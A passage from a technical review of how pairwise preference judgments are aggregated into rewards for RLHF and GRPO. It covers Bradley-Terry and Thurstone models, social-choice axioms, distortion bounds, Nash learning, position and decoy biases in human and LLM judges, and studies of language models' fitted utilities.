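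Their remedy is to predict a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. Answers on which the two criteria conflict get a wide distribution, so a developer can be pessimistic and score each answer by a value from the low end of its distribution. In one version, this cut the rate at which the reward model preferred harmful answers from 32% to 13% without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness. The researchers tested the reward model only on choices between prepared answers and did not train a policy with it.

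### Following the majority on each pair

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the neglect of strong preferences as an unequal weighting of judges. It assumes that each judge's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the feature differences between compared answers are normally distributed. Under these assumptions, the Bradley-Terry fit is proportional to a weighted average of the judges' utilities. Each judge's weight is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the compared pairs, where *p* is the judge's chance of choosing one answer over the other. Because *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero when *p* is near 0 or 1, judges who are nearly certain about every pair get almost no weight.

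The sign estimator replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a count of mistakes. It selects the utility function whose ordering agrees with the most verdicts, regardless of the size of the utility gaps. In the example with five judges, it ranks A first because the order A, B, C agrees with 11 of the 15 verdicts, while the order B, A, C agrees with 10.

This recovers the order of average utility if judges' deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that a deviation in one direction is as likely as an equal deviation in the other. The majority on every pair then favours the answer with the higher average utility. The normally distributed preferences that economists often assume are symmetric, but Aouad and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry fit can be biased even for these.

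In the 60/40 example, the judges' gaps aren't spread symmetrically around their average. The average gap is 0.4 in favour of B, and a judge's gap differs from it by 2.4 towards A with probability 0.6 or by 3.6 towards B with probability 0.4. The sign estimator therefore picks A, as Bradley-Terry does. When only two answers are compared, the two methods always agree because both follow the pooled majority.

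Counting mistakes also makes the fit harder. The count changes in jumps, so it has no slope to follow. Aouad and colleagues instead train on a smooth approximation that they gradually sharpen. Under their assumptions, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of verdicts, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

The test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to another. With 200,000 verdicts, the Bradley-Terry fit ordered about 13% of pairs differently from the average utility, compared with less than 8% for the sign estimator, although nothing forced the preferences to be symmetric. The "true" utilities were a linear fit to the language model's estimates, so the result is encouraging but doesn't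 establish that the method would work as well with real annotators.

### When every judge prefers the answer with the lower score

Another way to assess a voting rule is to check whether it has the properties it should. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test two in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires that if every judge prefers one answer to another, the rule ranks the preferred answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking. They prove that reward models that are linear in an answer's features can violate both properties when trained with the Bradley-Terry loss or any of a broad class of similar losses.

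An example adapted from their proof shows how the first failure arises. Two thirds of judges value length and accuracy equally, and the other third only want answers to be short. Answer A has 2 more units of length and 1 more unit of accuracy than answer C, and answer B has 1 more of each than C. The majority ranks the answers A, B, C and the minority ranks them C, B, A, so the Bradley-Terry fit spaces them evenly. A and B differ only by one unit of length, so that unit accounts for the whole gap between them. B and C also differ by one unit of length, plus one of accuracy, but the gap is the same size, so accuracy gets no weight and the fitted reward depends only on length.

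If an answer C′ is 0.1 units shorter than C and 0.2 units more accurate, the majority prefers it for its accuracy and the minority for its brevity, but the fitted reward ranks it below C. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that such errors can persist even when near-copies like C′ are in the training data and every judge prefers them.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the fitted weights. The limit arises when judges disagree, because large reward differences on disputed pairs increase the loss. Common or large differences between answers then determine how the fit uses the weights, and a small difference on which everyone agrees may have too little influence. More flexible reward functions don't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with polynomials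 of any fixed degree and with small neural networks of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters are bounded.

Changing the data can help. Hollender and Kraiczy recover Pareto optimality for linear rewards in an idealised setting where the differences between compared answers have equal length and point in all directions equally often, but majority consistency can still fail. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead changes the algorithm and reports fewer violations of both properties than linear Bradley-Terry.

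A scale fitted separately to each group avoids the Pareto failure if the judges compare every pair equally often, because each answer has its own free utility. If every judge ranks C′ above C, then C′ beats every other answer at least as often as C does and also beats C, so it has more wins. Majority consistency still fails, as the five-judge example shows. These theorems don't establish how often either failure occurs in a large reward model trained on real data.

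### How much average utility the fit can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the result can be by a method's *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. The paper assumes that every judge's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a judge prefers *x* to *y* with probability σ(β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))). Here β measures how consistently judges follow their utilities and is unrelated to the KL penalty. At β = 4, a judge prefers an answer worth 1 to an answer worth 0 about 98% of the time.

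If each judge gives only one verdict, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

even with unlimited judges. This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.07 at β = 4 and 5 at β = 10. It grows because more consistent judges reveal less about how strongly they feel.

The proof uses a population of judges whose verdicts don't reveal the best answer. Suppose β is 4, and 17% of judges assign utility 1 to one special answer and 0 to all the others. The remaining 83% assign 0 to the special answer and 0.1 to each of the others. Each answer then has an even chance of winning any comparison, because the minority's strong preference for the special answer offsets the majority's mild preference against it. The special answer has an average utility of 0.17 and the others about 0.083, but if there are many answers, a method that sees only the verdicts can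 do little better than guess which one is special.

Without a KL limit, training on a Bradley-Terry reward ends at the Borda winner. The Borda winner's distortion is at most the square of the expression above, which is 4.3 at β = 4. For large β, it is at least roughly β, about twice the unavoidable minimum.

A limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model can make the loss much larger. Suppose almost all the comparisons are against an excellent answer *c* that the policy can hardly ever produce, so in practice it has to choose between *a* and *b*. At β = 10, nearly everyone assigns a utility of 1 to *c*, 0.1 to *a* and 0 to *b*, while one judge in 5,000 assigns 1 to *b* and 0 to the others. Both *a* and *b* almost always lose to *c*, but the rare judges give *b* slightly more wins than *a*. The fit therefore ranks *b* above *a*, although *a* has about 500 times the average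 utility.

Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion in this setting can grow exponentially with β. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded. Their construction requires training comparisons very different from the answers the policy can give. A group sampled from the current policy does not have this mismatch, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the reference model.

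Developers who know which groups their users belong to can also give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy that does this, even when groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone got the same mixture. The method used only one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers measured the outcome with the ratings themselves.

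### Asking how much better an answer is

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue for collecting *cardinal* feedback, meaning numbers that express how much better one answer is than another. Their argument applies even to a single developer with consistent preferences, who has to choose between models that do well on different prompts. Suppose one model corrects dangerous medical advice on one prompt, and another has slightly better style on two. Comparisons favour the second model by two wins to one, even if the medical correction matters hundreds of times more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only comparisons can always choose the model the developer prefers.

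Bradley-Terry estimates strength of preference from how often an answer wins. But correcting an obvious spelling mistake might make an answer win nearly every comparison, and so might removing dangerous advice.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked annotators how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace one answer with another. They collected more than 25,000 judgements, and annotators reported that each took about 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. The test favours the model trained on amounts, since it is also scored on amounts, but it shows that the amounts are not just noise. Whitfill and Slocum also report better scores on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, which compares chatbots' answers.

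Money doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing how much different people care. The payments were hypothetical, and what someone would pay depends partly on how much money they have. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This makes the amounts easier to combine but removes any evidence that one person cares more than another overall. The scaled amounts could still help in the 60/40 example if the minority felt more strongly about that pair than about most others.

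### When the best answer depends on its rivals

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when every judge is consistent. The three rankings that produced a cycle among the poems could also belong to three equal-sized groups of judges, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Even the gap between two items' fitted utilities then depends on which other items are included in the comparisons.

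A judge who always prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A compares every pair in a group of one A, four Bs and one C. A comparison between identical answers counts as half a win for each. A beats four of its five rivals, so its win rate is 0.8. Each B beats C, loses to A and ties with the other three Bs, so its win rate is 0.5. C beats only A, so its win rate is 0.2. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these results ranks the answers in the same order, with utilities of 1.21, 0 and −1.21. It predicts that A beats C 92% of the time, although the judge always prefers C to A.

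Training on these scores makes A more common. Once a group contains four As, one B and one C, C has the highest win rate, at 0.8, while A has 0.5 and B has 0.2. This starts the circling described earlier, from A to C to B and back to A.

A simple model shows that this circling need not die out. In the model, the logarithm of each answer's probability changes at a rate equal to the answer's win rate against the current policy minus the policy's average of one half. The three win rates always add up to 1.5, so the three rates of change add up to zero and the product of the probabilities stays constant. That product is largest at an equal mixture, so the policy can't approach that mixture and circles instead. With updates of finite size, the product shrinks at each step and the circles widen until one answer has a probability near zero. A KL penalty can counteract this.

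Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out another problem with reward models trained on a fixed data set. Such a model implicitly compares each answer with the answers in its training data, so its scores depend on the policy that produced those answers. In one of their examples, three types of people have slightly different preferences that form a cycle when pooled. Optimising a Bradley-Terry reward produces only answer 1 if the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, but only answer 2 if they make up 34%, 33% and 33%.

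### Treating preference as a game

Munos and colleagues propose dropping the scale. They train a preference model that reads two answers and predicts how often people would prefer the first, so it can represent cycles. The goal is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

This is a two-player game in which each player chooses a policy and tries to give the preferred answer. At its Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by switching policies. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. For the judge who always follows the cycle, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C equally often. In the example with three types of people, it gives each answer about a third of the time under either set of shares.

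The game also ignores strength of preference. In the 60/40 example, A wins 54% of the time, so the equilibrium policy always gives A. In the five-judge example it also gives A, because A beats every rival, whereas Bradley-Terry would choose B. Gölz and colleagues nevertheless prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, with or without a KL limit and however developers choose the pairs. An equilibrium policy must win at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility, and this limits how far its own average utility can fall below that policy's.

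Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) show in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single policy can find the equilibrium by playing against itself. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), samples several answers, compares them, and uses the share of comparisons each answer wins as its reward. An answer's win rate within its group therefore estimates its reward in this game, although the theory doesn't include GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

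SPO's guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, because the current policy may keep circling the equilibrium. In one experiment, Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot using cyclic preferences about the direction in which it walked. Its final position moved in full circles as training went on. The average over training matched the expected solution, but no single policy did. Storing every past language model and choosing one at random for each answer would be impractical, so the practical version of SPO returns the policy that does best on validation data.

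Other algorithms guarantee that the final policy converges. In Nash-MD, introduced by Munos and colleagues, the current policy plays each round against a blend of itself and the reference model. After *T* updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(*T* + 1)), where τ is the weight of the KL penalty. With a weight of 0.04, this bound falls to 1 after about 5,000 updates, though actual convergence may be faster. The proof assumes exact preferences and a separate probability for every answer. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) proves a similar rate for another self-play method, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) adapts the approach to image generators.

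SPO, like fitting a scale to each group, needs several answers to each prompt and a judge throughout training. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) looks for an equilibrium among *N* sampled answers without retraining the policy, and the number of comparisons it needs is proportional to *N*².

The experiments offer only limited support. With three options and cyclic preferences, SPO came very close to the equilibrium, while a policy trained on a continually updated reward model usually ended up choosing a single option. Swamy and colleagues did not test SPO on language models. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and used a larger language model to compare the summaries. The best Nash-MD version beat a conventionally trained model 60% of the time, while plain self-play beat it only 49% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the Nash-MD and conventional approaches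 used different learned models and that the experiment was not meant to show that either is superior.

### When disagreement is mostly noise

Defenders of a single scale can reply that much disagreement is error. As Ge, Halpern and colleagues note, maximum likelihood suits judges who are all trying to estimate the same thing but make different mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this for judges whose utility for each answer is the average utility plus a random deviation. If the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, then under mild further conditions the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the answers by average utility. Thurstone's Case V satisfies these conditions.

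Real differences in taste can also be harmless. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the policy is free to give it, Nash learning loses almost no average utility, however much people disagree about the other answers.

If disagreement is noise, the limits of a single scale help. Bradley-Terry estimates far fewer numbers than a method that represents every pair separately, and it combines evidence from all the comparisons to estimate them. When three answers are equally good and each pair is judged once, the verdicts form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance. A method that treats those cycles as real preferences is fitting noise. Swamy and colleagues found some evidence of this advantage when they randomly flipped verdicts in simulated control tasks. SPO matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others,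 which they attribute to the reward model averaging out the errors.

Lambert notes that it is still an open question whether annotators' disagreement is noise or signal. We can't tell which from pooled data with one verdict per judge, because a 54% win rate could come from two opposed groups or from one population of judges who can barely tell the answers apart. Asking each judge the same question twice would help. In the 60/40 example, a judge's two verdicts agree 86% of the time, whereas if all judges had the same slight preference for A, they would agree only about 50% of the time. The second question has to come late enough that judges don't just repeat the verdict they remember.

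Repeating a comparison is less informative when the judge is a language model. It measures how consistent the model is, but a model trained on pooled human preferences can give the same answer every time to a question on which the people who supplied those preferences disagree.

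## Measurements of human and machine judges

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models make two testable predictions about a judge's verdicts. The judge should not repeatedly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and adding a poor answer to a group should not change which of the other answers the judge considers best. Psychologists tested both predictions on people decades before anyone used a language model as a judge.

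### Cycles in human choices

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for preference cycles using five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each successive gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the chance as the shaded part of a disc, where a difference of 1/24 is hard to notice. Tversky expected them to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better chance when comparing the two extremes, which would create a cycle.

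Tversky ran a preliminary session with 18 students and picked eight whose choices suggested this pattern. Each of the eight then compared every pair 20 times, and most produced the predicted cycle. Because Tversky selected the students this way, the experiment can show that some people behave like this but not how many.

Even that conclusion is disputed. Tversky tested a weaker condition than the strong stochastic transitivity that Bradley-Terry and Case V imply. It requires only that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, A also beats C at least half the time. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne pointed out that Tversky had compared the test statistic with the wrong distribution, because the condition is a set of inequalities. In their corrected analysis, only one of the eight students violated the condition significantly.

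Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober added a different objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Suppose a person's ranking changes from one occasion to the next, and is equally often each of the three rankings that produced the cycle among the poems. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A two thirds of the time each, although the person never holds a cyclic preference. No single ranking can satisfy all three of these preferences at once, so any mixture of rankings must obey

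$$P(A \text{ beats } B) + P(B \text{ beats } C) + P(C \text{ beats } A) \le 2$$

They found that the data from many experiments designed to produce cycles were consistent with mixtures of this kind. Michael Birnbaum replied that their analysis assumes a person's repeated choices are independent, which may not be true.

This defence of human consistency does not justify using the Bradley-Terry model, which can't produce win rates of two thirds all the way round a cycle. A person whose ranking keeps changing has no fixed utilities to recover, even if every ranking is sensible. But the 1985 reanalysis suggests that strong cycles are uncommon even among people selected for them, which is reassuring for anyone fitting a scale.

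### An inferior option that changes the choice

The evidence against independence of irrelevant alternatives is stronger. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto asked students to choose between products such as cars, restaurants and beers, each described on two attributes. Suppose one restaurant has better food and another is closer. The researchers would add a third that is as far away as the first, with food that is worse than the first's but better than the second's. Nobody has a reason to pick the third restaurant over the first, and hardly anyone picked such options, but adding them increased the share of students who chose options like the first.

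Huber, Payne and Puto's result contradicts every model in which the judge draws an impression of each option and picks the one with the best impression, even if the impressions are correlated, whereas Debreu's example of the two symphony recordings was a problem only for models with independent noise. In such a model, if the first restaurant makes the best impression of the three, it also makes a better impression than the second, so adding a third can never increase the first restaurant's share. Because its share did increase, the added option must have changed how people saw the other two.

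The effect may depend on how people learn about the options. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it largely disappeared when people saw pictures or tasted samples instead of reading numbers. Experiments that use numbers may therefore be a poor guide to how people judge poems or images.

### A formal test of fit

Testing one prediction at a time can miss other ways the model is wrong. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) presents a test of whether any set of utilities could explain all the win rates at once. The test covers every model in which the chance that *i* beats *j* is a fixed function of the difference between their utilities, including Bradley-Terry and Case V.

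The test splits the verdicts on each pair into two halves and fits the utilities to one half, which gives a predicted win rate *p̂*ᵢⱼ for each pair. It then checks the predictions against the other half. If *i* won *w* of its *k* comparisons with *j* in that half, the pair contributes

$$\frac{w(w-1)}{k(k-1)} - 2\hat p_{ij}\frac{w}{k} + \hat p_{ij}^2$$

to the total. The obvious measure, the squared difference between *w*/*k* and *p̂*ᵢⱼ, would be above zero even for a perfect model, because *w*/*k* varies by chance. The first term corrects for this, so that on average the contribution equals the squared difference between the pair's true win rate and the prediction. For example, if the model predicts 60% and *i* wins eight of ten, the squared difference is 0.04 but the pair contributes only 0.02.

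Makur and Singh simulate 400 data sets from the model and count a total as too large if it exceeds 95% of the simulated totals. When judges compare every pair *k* times, the smallest typical error the test can detect is proportional to 1/√(*nk*), where *n* is the number of items. In simulations, the test made fewer mistakes when it used all the data for both steps, but the theoretical guarantees require separate data for each step.

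Makur and Singh applied the test to people's votes on chatbots, using up to 200 votes per pair and many random splits. With small sets of chatbots, the test statistic exceeded the threshold in about 10% of the splits, not far above the 5% expected if the model were true. With 21 chatbots, it did so in about 60%, for both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone. Makur and Singh suggest that a group of about nine is small enough for an accurate fit. The test also becomes more sensitive as the number of items grows, which may explain part of the increase.

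They also tested results from 12 basketball teams. A model with one fixed strength per team fitted a few recent seasons but not longer periods, presumably because teams change. In both data sets, the test treated "*i* against *j*" and "*j* against *i*" as separate contests, so an advantage for the home team or for the answer shown first counts as a failure of the model. A rejection could therefore be due to position, disagreement between voters, or something else, and the test doesn't identify which.

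The test cannot check the fit for a typical training group. It uses a pair only if the second half contains at least two verdicts on it, and a group usually has one or two verdicts per pair in total. A developer could question the judge many more times about a few groups, but if the judge is a model that repeats its mistakes, the extra verdicts would make the sample look larger than it is.

### Cycles and position bias in machine judges

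Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured cycles using AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbots' responses to instructions. They chose sets of three chatbots, had the judge compare each pair of responses in both orders, and counted the instructions on which its averaged preferences formed a cycle. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23%. Random verdicts would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was only slightly more consistent than chance.

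Xu and colleagues found no such cycles among 20 chatbots when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions. Rankings based on a common opponent still depended on which chatbot was used, and they agreed less well with people's votes than a Bradley-Terry fit to all pairs did. A scale fitted to a training group covers only one prompt, so it does not benefit from this averaging. The group's answers also come from the same policy, so they are likely to be similar in quality. If 8.5% of the 56 possible triples in a group of eight formed cycles, the group would contain about five cycles.

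Both judges are now several generations old, and newer ones probably do better. But rewording the question may not be enough. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that Xu and colleagues tried six prompt templates with limited success.

Xu and colleagues found that position bias contributes to cycles but is not the only cause. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on position bias in a recent image judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. When the judge saw each pair once, it chose the image shown first 62.5% of the time. When it saw pairs of highly ranked images in both orders, its two verdicts conflicted for 45% of pairs.

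Suppose the judge's log-odds for the image shown first are the utility gap between the images plus a constant *b*. When the gap is smaller than *b*, whichever image is shown first wins, so the two orders conflict and counting votes gives a tie. Adding the log-odds for the same image across the two orders cancels *b* and leaves twice the gap, so even a small preference can be detected. If the bias varies with the order or the images, it doesn't cancel completely.

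Because of position bias, a judge like this one would split its votes on nearly half of such close pairs. Those splits would help set the distances in a Bradley-Terry fit, as they may have done for the goldfish poems.

### Fifty worse images

Chang and colleagues then tested what happens when a judge sees several images in one message. They took 300 prompts, each with nine generated images that people had ranked, and used the top three as contenders A, B and C. They added a fourth image and asked the judge to pick the best.

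The added image, or decoy, had to be worse by the judge's own standards. When the judge rated each image alone out of ten, the decoy had to score at least one point below both A and B. It also had to lose to both in two-image comparisons, whichever image came first. The researchers tried up to fifty decoys for each set, one at a time, and recorded whether the winner was the same every time.

Fifty attempts will sometimes change a close result by chance. As a control, Chang and colleagues took one decoy from each set and made fifty nearly identical copies by shifting it slightly and changing its brightness. The table gives the share of sets in which the winner changed with the different decoys and with the copies, along with 95% intervals for the difference. This difference measures how much the content of the added image matters.

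| Judge | Fifty decoys | Fifty copies of one decoy | Difference (points) | Difference with two-image questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 9.0% | 31.1 (26.0 to 36.7) | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% | 22.4 (17.4 to 27.4) | 1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% | 23.5 (18.8 to 28.5) | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% | 27.2 (21.8 to 32.6) | 0.3 |
| UnifiedReward-qwen-7B | 46.4% | 17.6% | 28.9 (23.0 to 34.7) | 0.4 |

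The decoys hardly ever won. For Qwen3-VL-32B, they won 0.1% of trials, so almost all the changes were between contenders. In one example, the judge confidently picked A from the three contenders. The researchers then added an image made for a different prompt, which the judge had rated 1.1 out of 10, and the judge switched to B with near certainty.

These percentages count sets in which at least one of fifty decoys changed the winner, which happens much more often than any particular decoy changing it. A single decoy changed the winner about as often as a single copy or a plain grey square did, and ordinary images that nobody had screened for low quality had as much effect. Anything else in the message can therefore shift the judge's choice, whether or not it is inferior. The decoys matter because a consistent judge would have ignored them.

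Averaging over different orders of the images did not solve the problem. With Qwen3-VL-32B, it reduced changes caused by the copies from 17.1% to 13.7%, but changes caused by decoys fell only from 39.5% to 38.5%. The judges answered without written reasoning, so a judge that reasons first might behave differently.

Similar changes occur in groups of the kind used for GRPO. Chang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B judge groups of eight images that one generator had made for the same prompt. Reordering the images changed the top pick in 62.5% of groups and the sign of at least one image's advantage in 89%. They then kept seven images and varied the eighth, using only images that lost to all seven. The pick among the other seven changed in more groups when the eighth images differed than when they were copies of a single image, a difference of 17.6 percentage points. Training could therefore make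 an image more or less likely because of a losing image in the same group.

### Why two-image questions help

When a judge sees only images A and B, the other images in the group can't affect the answer. If the judge's answers are otherwise repeatable, adding image D leaves every existing comparison unchanged. D can then affect which image wins only through the rule that combines the comparisons.

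If D loses to every other image, it gives each of them one more win and leaves their order unchanged. The decoys lost to every other image in 99.6% of the messages. The order can still change when the judge's preferences form a cycle. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and A leads because of the size of its margins. D is then added, and it beats A but loses to B and C. B and C now have two wins each and A has one, so B becomes the winner.

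Their method, Swap-Pair, handles this case with a rule from tournament theory. It removes any image X if another image beats both X and everything X beats. C beats D and also beats A, the only image D beats, so D drops out and A stays first. Chang and colleagues prove that adding an image the rule removes never changes the winner, as long as the two-image answers stay fixed. The small differences in the last column of the table come from decoys that the rule did not remove.

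GRPO calculates an answer's advantage relative to the rest of its group, so the advantage can change even when the order is stable and the judge is perfect. If four answers have three, two, one and no wins, the third has an advantage of −0.45. If a fifth answer joins and loses to all of them, the third answer's advantage rises to zero.

Asking about two images at a time also selected better images. On a benchmark where people had rated nine images per prompt, Swap-Pair's picks achieved 38.0% of the possible gain in human rating over a random choice, compared with 27.6% for showing all the images together and 31.0% for rating each one alone. Counting votes from both orders achieved 35.1%, which suggests that the log-odds contain useful information about pairs on which the votes conflict. Swap-Pair needs 56 questions for a group of eight images, while showing them all together needs one. Chang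 and colleagues also trained image generators on these judgements.

### Utilities for a language model's own choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used the same statistics to study which outcomes language models say they prefer, rather than how judges compare answers to a prompt. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They generally asked each question ten times and averaged over both orders of the outcomes.

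The researchers fitted a Thurstone model in which every outcome has its own mean and variance. An adaptive procedure chose which pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes with similar fitted means and few comparisons so far. They then checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the AI model's choices on other pairs. Accuracy rose steadily with the AI models' scale, and the chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% for the largest models. They concluded that large models have coherent value systems.

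Later studies found similarly good fits. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) had GPT-5.1 compare every pair of 144 teaching scenarios ten times. The model's preferences were transitive in 99.78% of the triples sampled, and the fitted utilities matched 92.8% of its choices. Many of the comparisons were easy because the scenarios included good, neutral and bad versions of each teaching principle.

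Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias as a way of expressing indifference. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to pick the option labelled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, which improved the fit. But averaging would also improve the fit if the models had slight preferences that position bias outweighed. Chang and colleagues' results with log-odds support this second explanation, at least for judges of images.

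Studies disagree about how far the preferences survive rewording. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, changed the phrasing and option labels, and placed the questions after long software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted means remained highly correlated. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes these as changes of form and examines how deployment context changes a model's preferences. It also notes that earlier questionnaire studies found large shifts when the prompt language, question order or answer format changed.

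Clarifying a question may affect the answers more than changing its form. An option stating that people of one religion survive an illness doesn't mention what happens to the people in the other option, so a model could compare the two as pieces of news instead of choosing whom to save. In an informal rerun of the released code with wording that made the trade-off explicit, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between religions and nationalities. One could argue that the new wording describes different outcomes, so the utilities need not match, but then the fitted scale would hold only for one wording of the question.

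### What a good fit proves

High accuracy on held-out pairs is evidence that a judge's choices follow a common ranking, since random choices would give 50%. It is much weaker evidence that the fitted distances between outcomes are right, because the Thurstone model always predicts that the outcome with the higher mean will win, whatever the size of the gap. Any two sets of utilities that put the outcomes in the same order therefore have the same accuracy.

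Yet some of the most striking claims in *Utility Engineering* depend on the distances between utilities. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of saving *N* people from each country, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e*^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference between their *b* values. An error of size *a* in one country's *b* therefore changes the rate by a factor of about 2.7. When *a* is small compared with the spread of the utilities, this error could have almost no effect on the correlations between utilities measured with different wordings.

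Mazeika and colleagues did run one test that bears on the distances between utilities. They asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its possible results. The two were closer in larger models, which a correct ranking alone would not guarantee. But Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found large inconsistencies when they asked six models for numbers, such as how much a person would pay for a flight or an apartment. They concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The cardinal feedback that Whitfill and Slocum recommend may therefore be unreliable if it is collected from a model instead of from people.

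A scale can also have high overall accuracy but fail on close comparisons. Suppose 30 answers fall into ten levels of quality, with three answers in each. The judge always prefers a higher level to a lower one, but its preferences within each level form a cycle. The best possible ranking still predicts 425 of the 435 pairs correctly, or 98%, and only 0.25% of all triples are cyclic. If a policy produces three answers on the same level, no set of utilities can describe the judge's preferences among them. Comparisons within a training group are mostly close ones like these, so high accuracy on a varied set of outcomes is weak evidence that a scale will fit them.

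A good fit also doesn't show that the utilities guide behaviour elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between utility and behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many options, but the scale doesn't explain many of the answers.

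Even repeated answers to the same questions may not come from one scale. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a single model's choices reflect several rankings, much as Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober proposed for people. If so, a single scale could predict most choices well without describing any of the rankings correctly.

Finally, a judge can be consistent and still judge badly. A judge that always picked the longer poem would never produce a cycle, would ignore every decoy and would give the same verdict whichever poem came first. Length would predict all its choices, and a policy trained on them would learn to write longer poems.

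## Training experiments that compare ratings, win rates and tournaments

A judge's verdicts affect a policy only through the rewards that developers compute from them. To find out which rewards work best, researchers have trained the same policy on the same prompts several times, changing how they question the judge or how they turn its answers into rewards. These experiments use ratings, win counts or knockout placings as rewards and don't fit a Bradley-Terry scale.

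### Ratings that bunch together

Much of this work began with the observation that a judge often gives nearly the same rating to every answer in a group. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on scores from existing reward models. Images made for the same prompt got tightly clustered scores, and GRPO magnified the small gaps between them. With the reward model HPSv2, scores kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. With another, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Wang and colleagues attribute both problems to the magnification of small score gaps, which they call an "illusory advantage".

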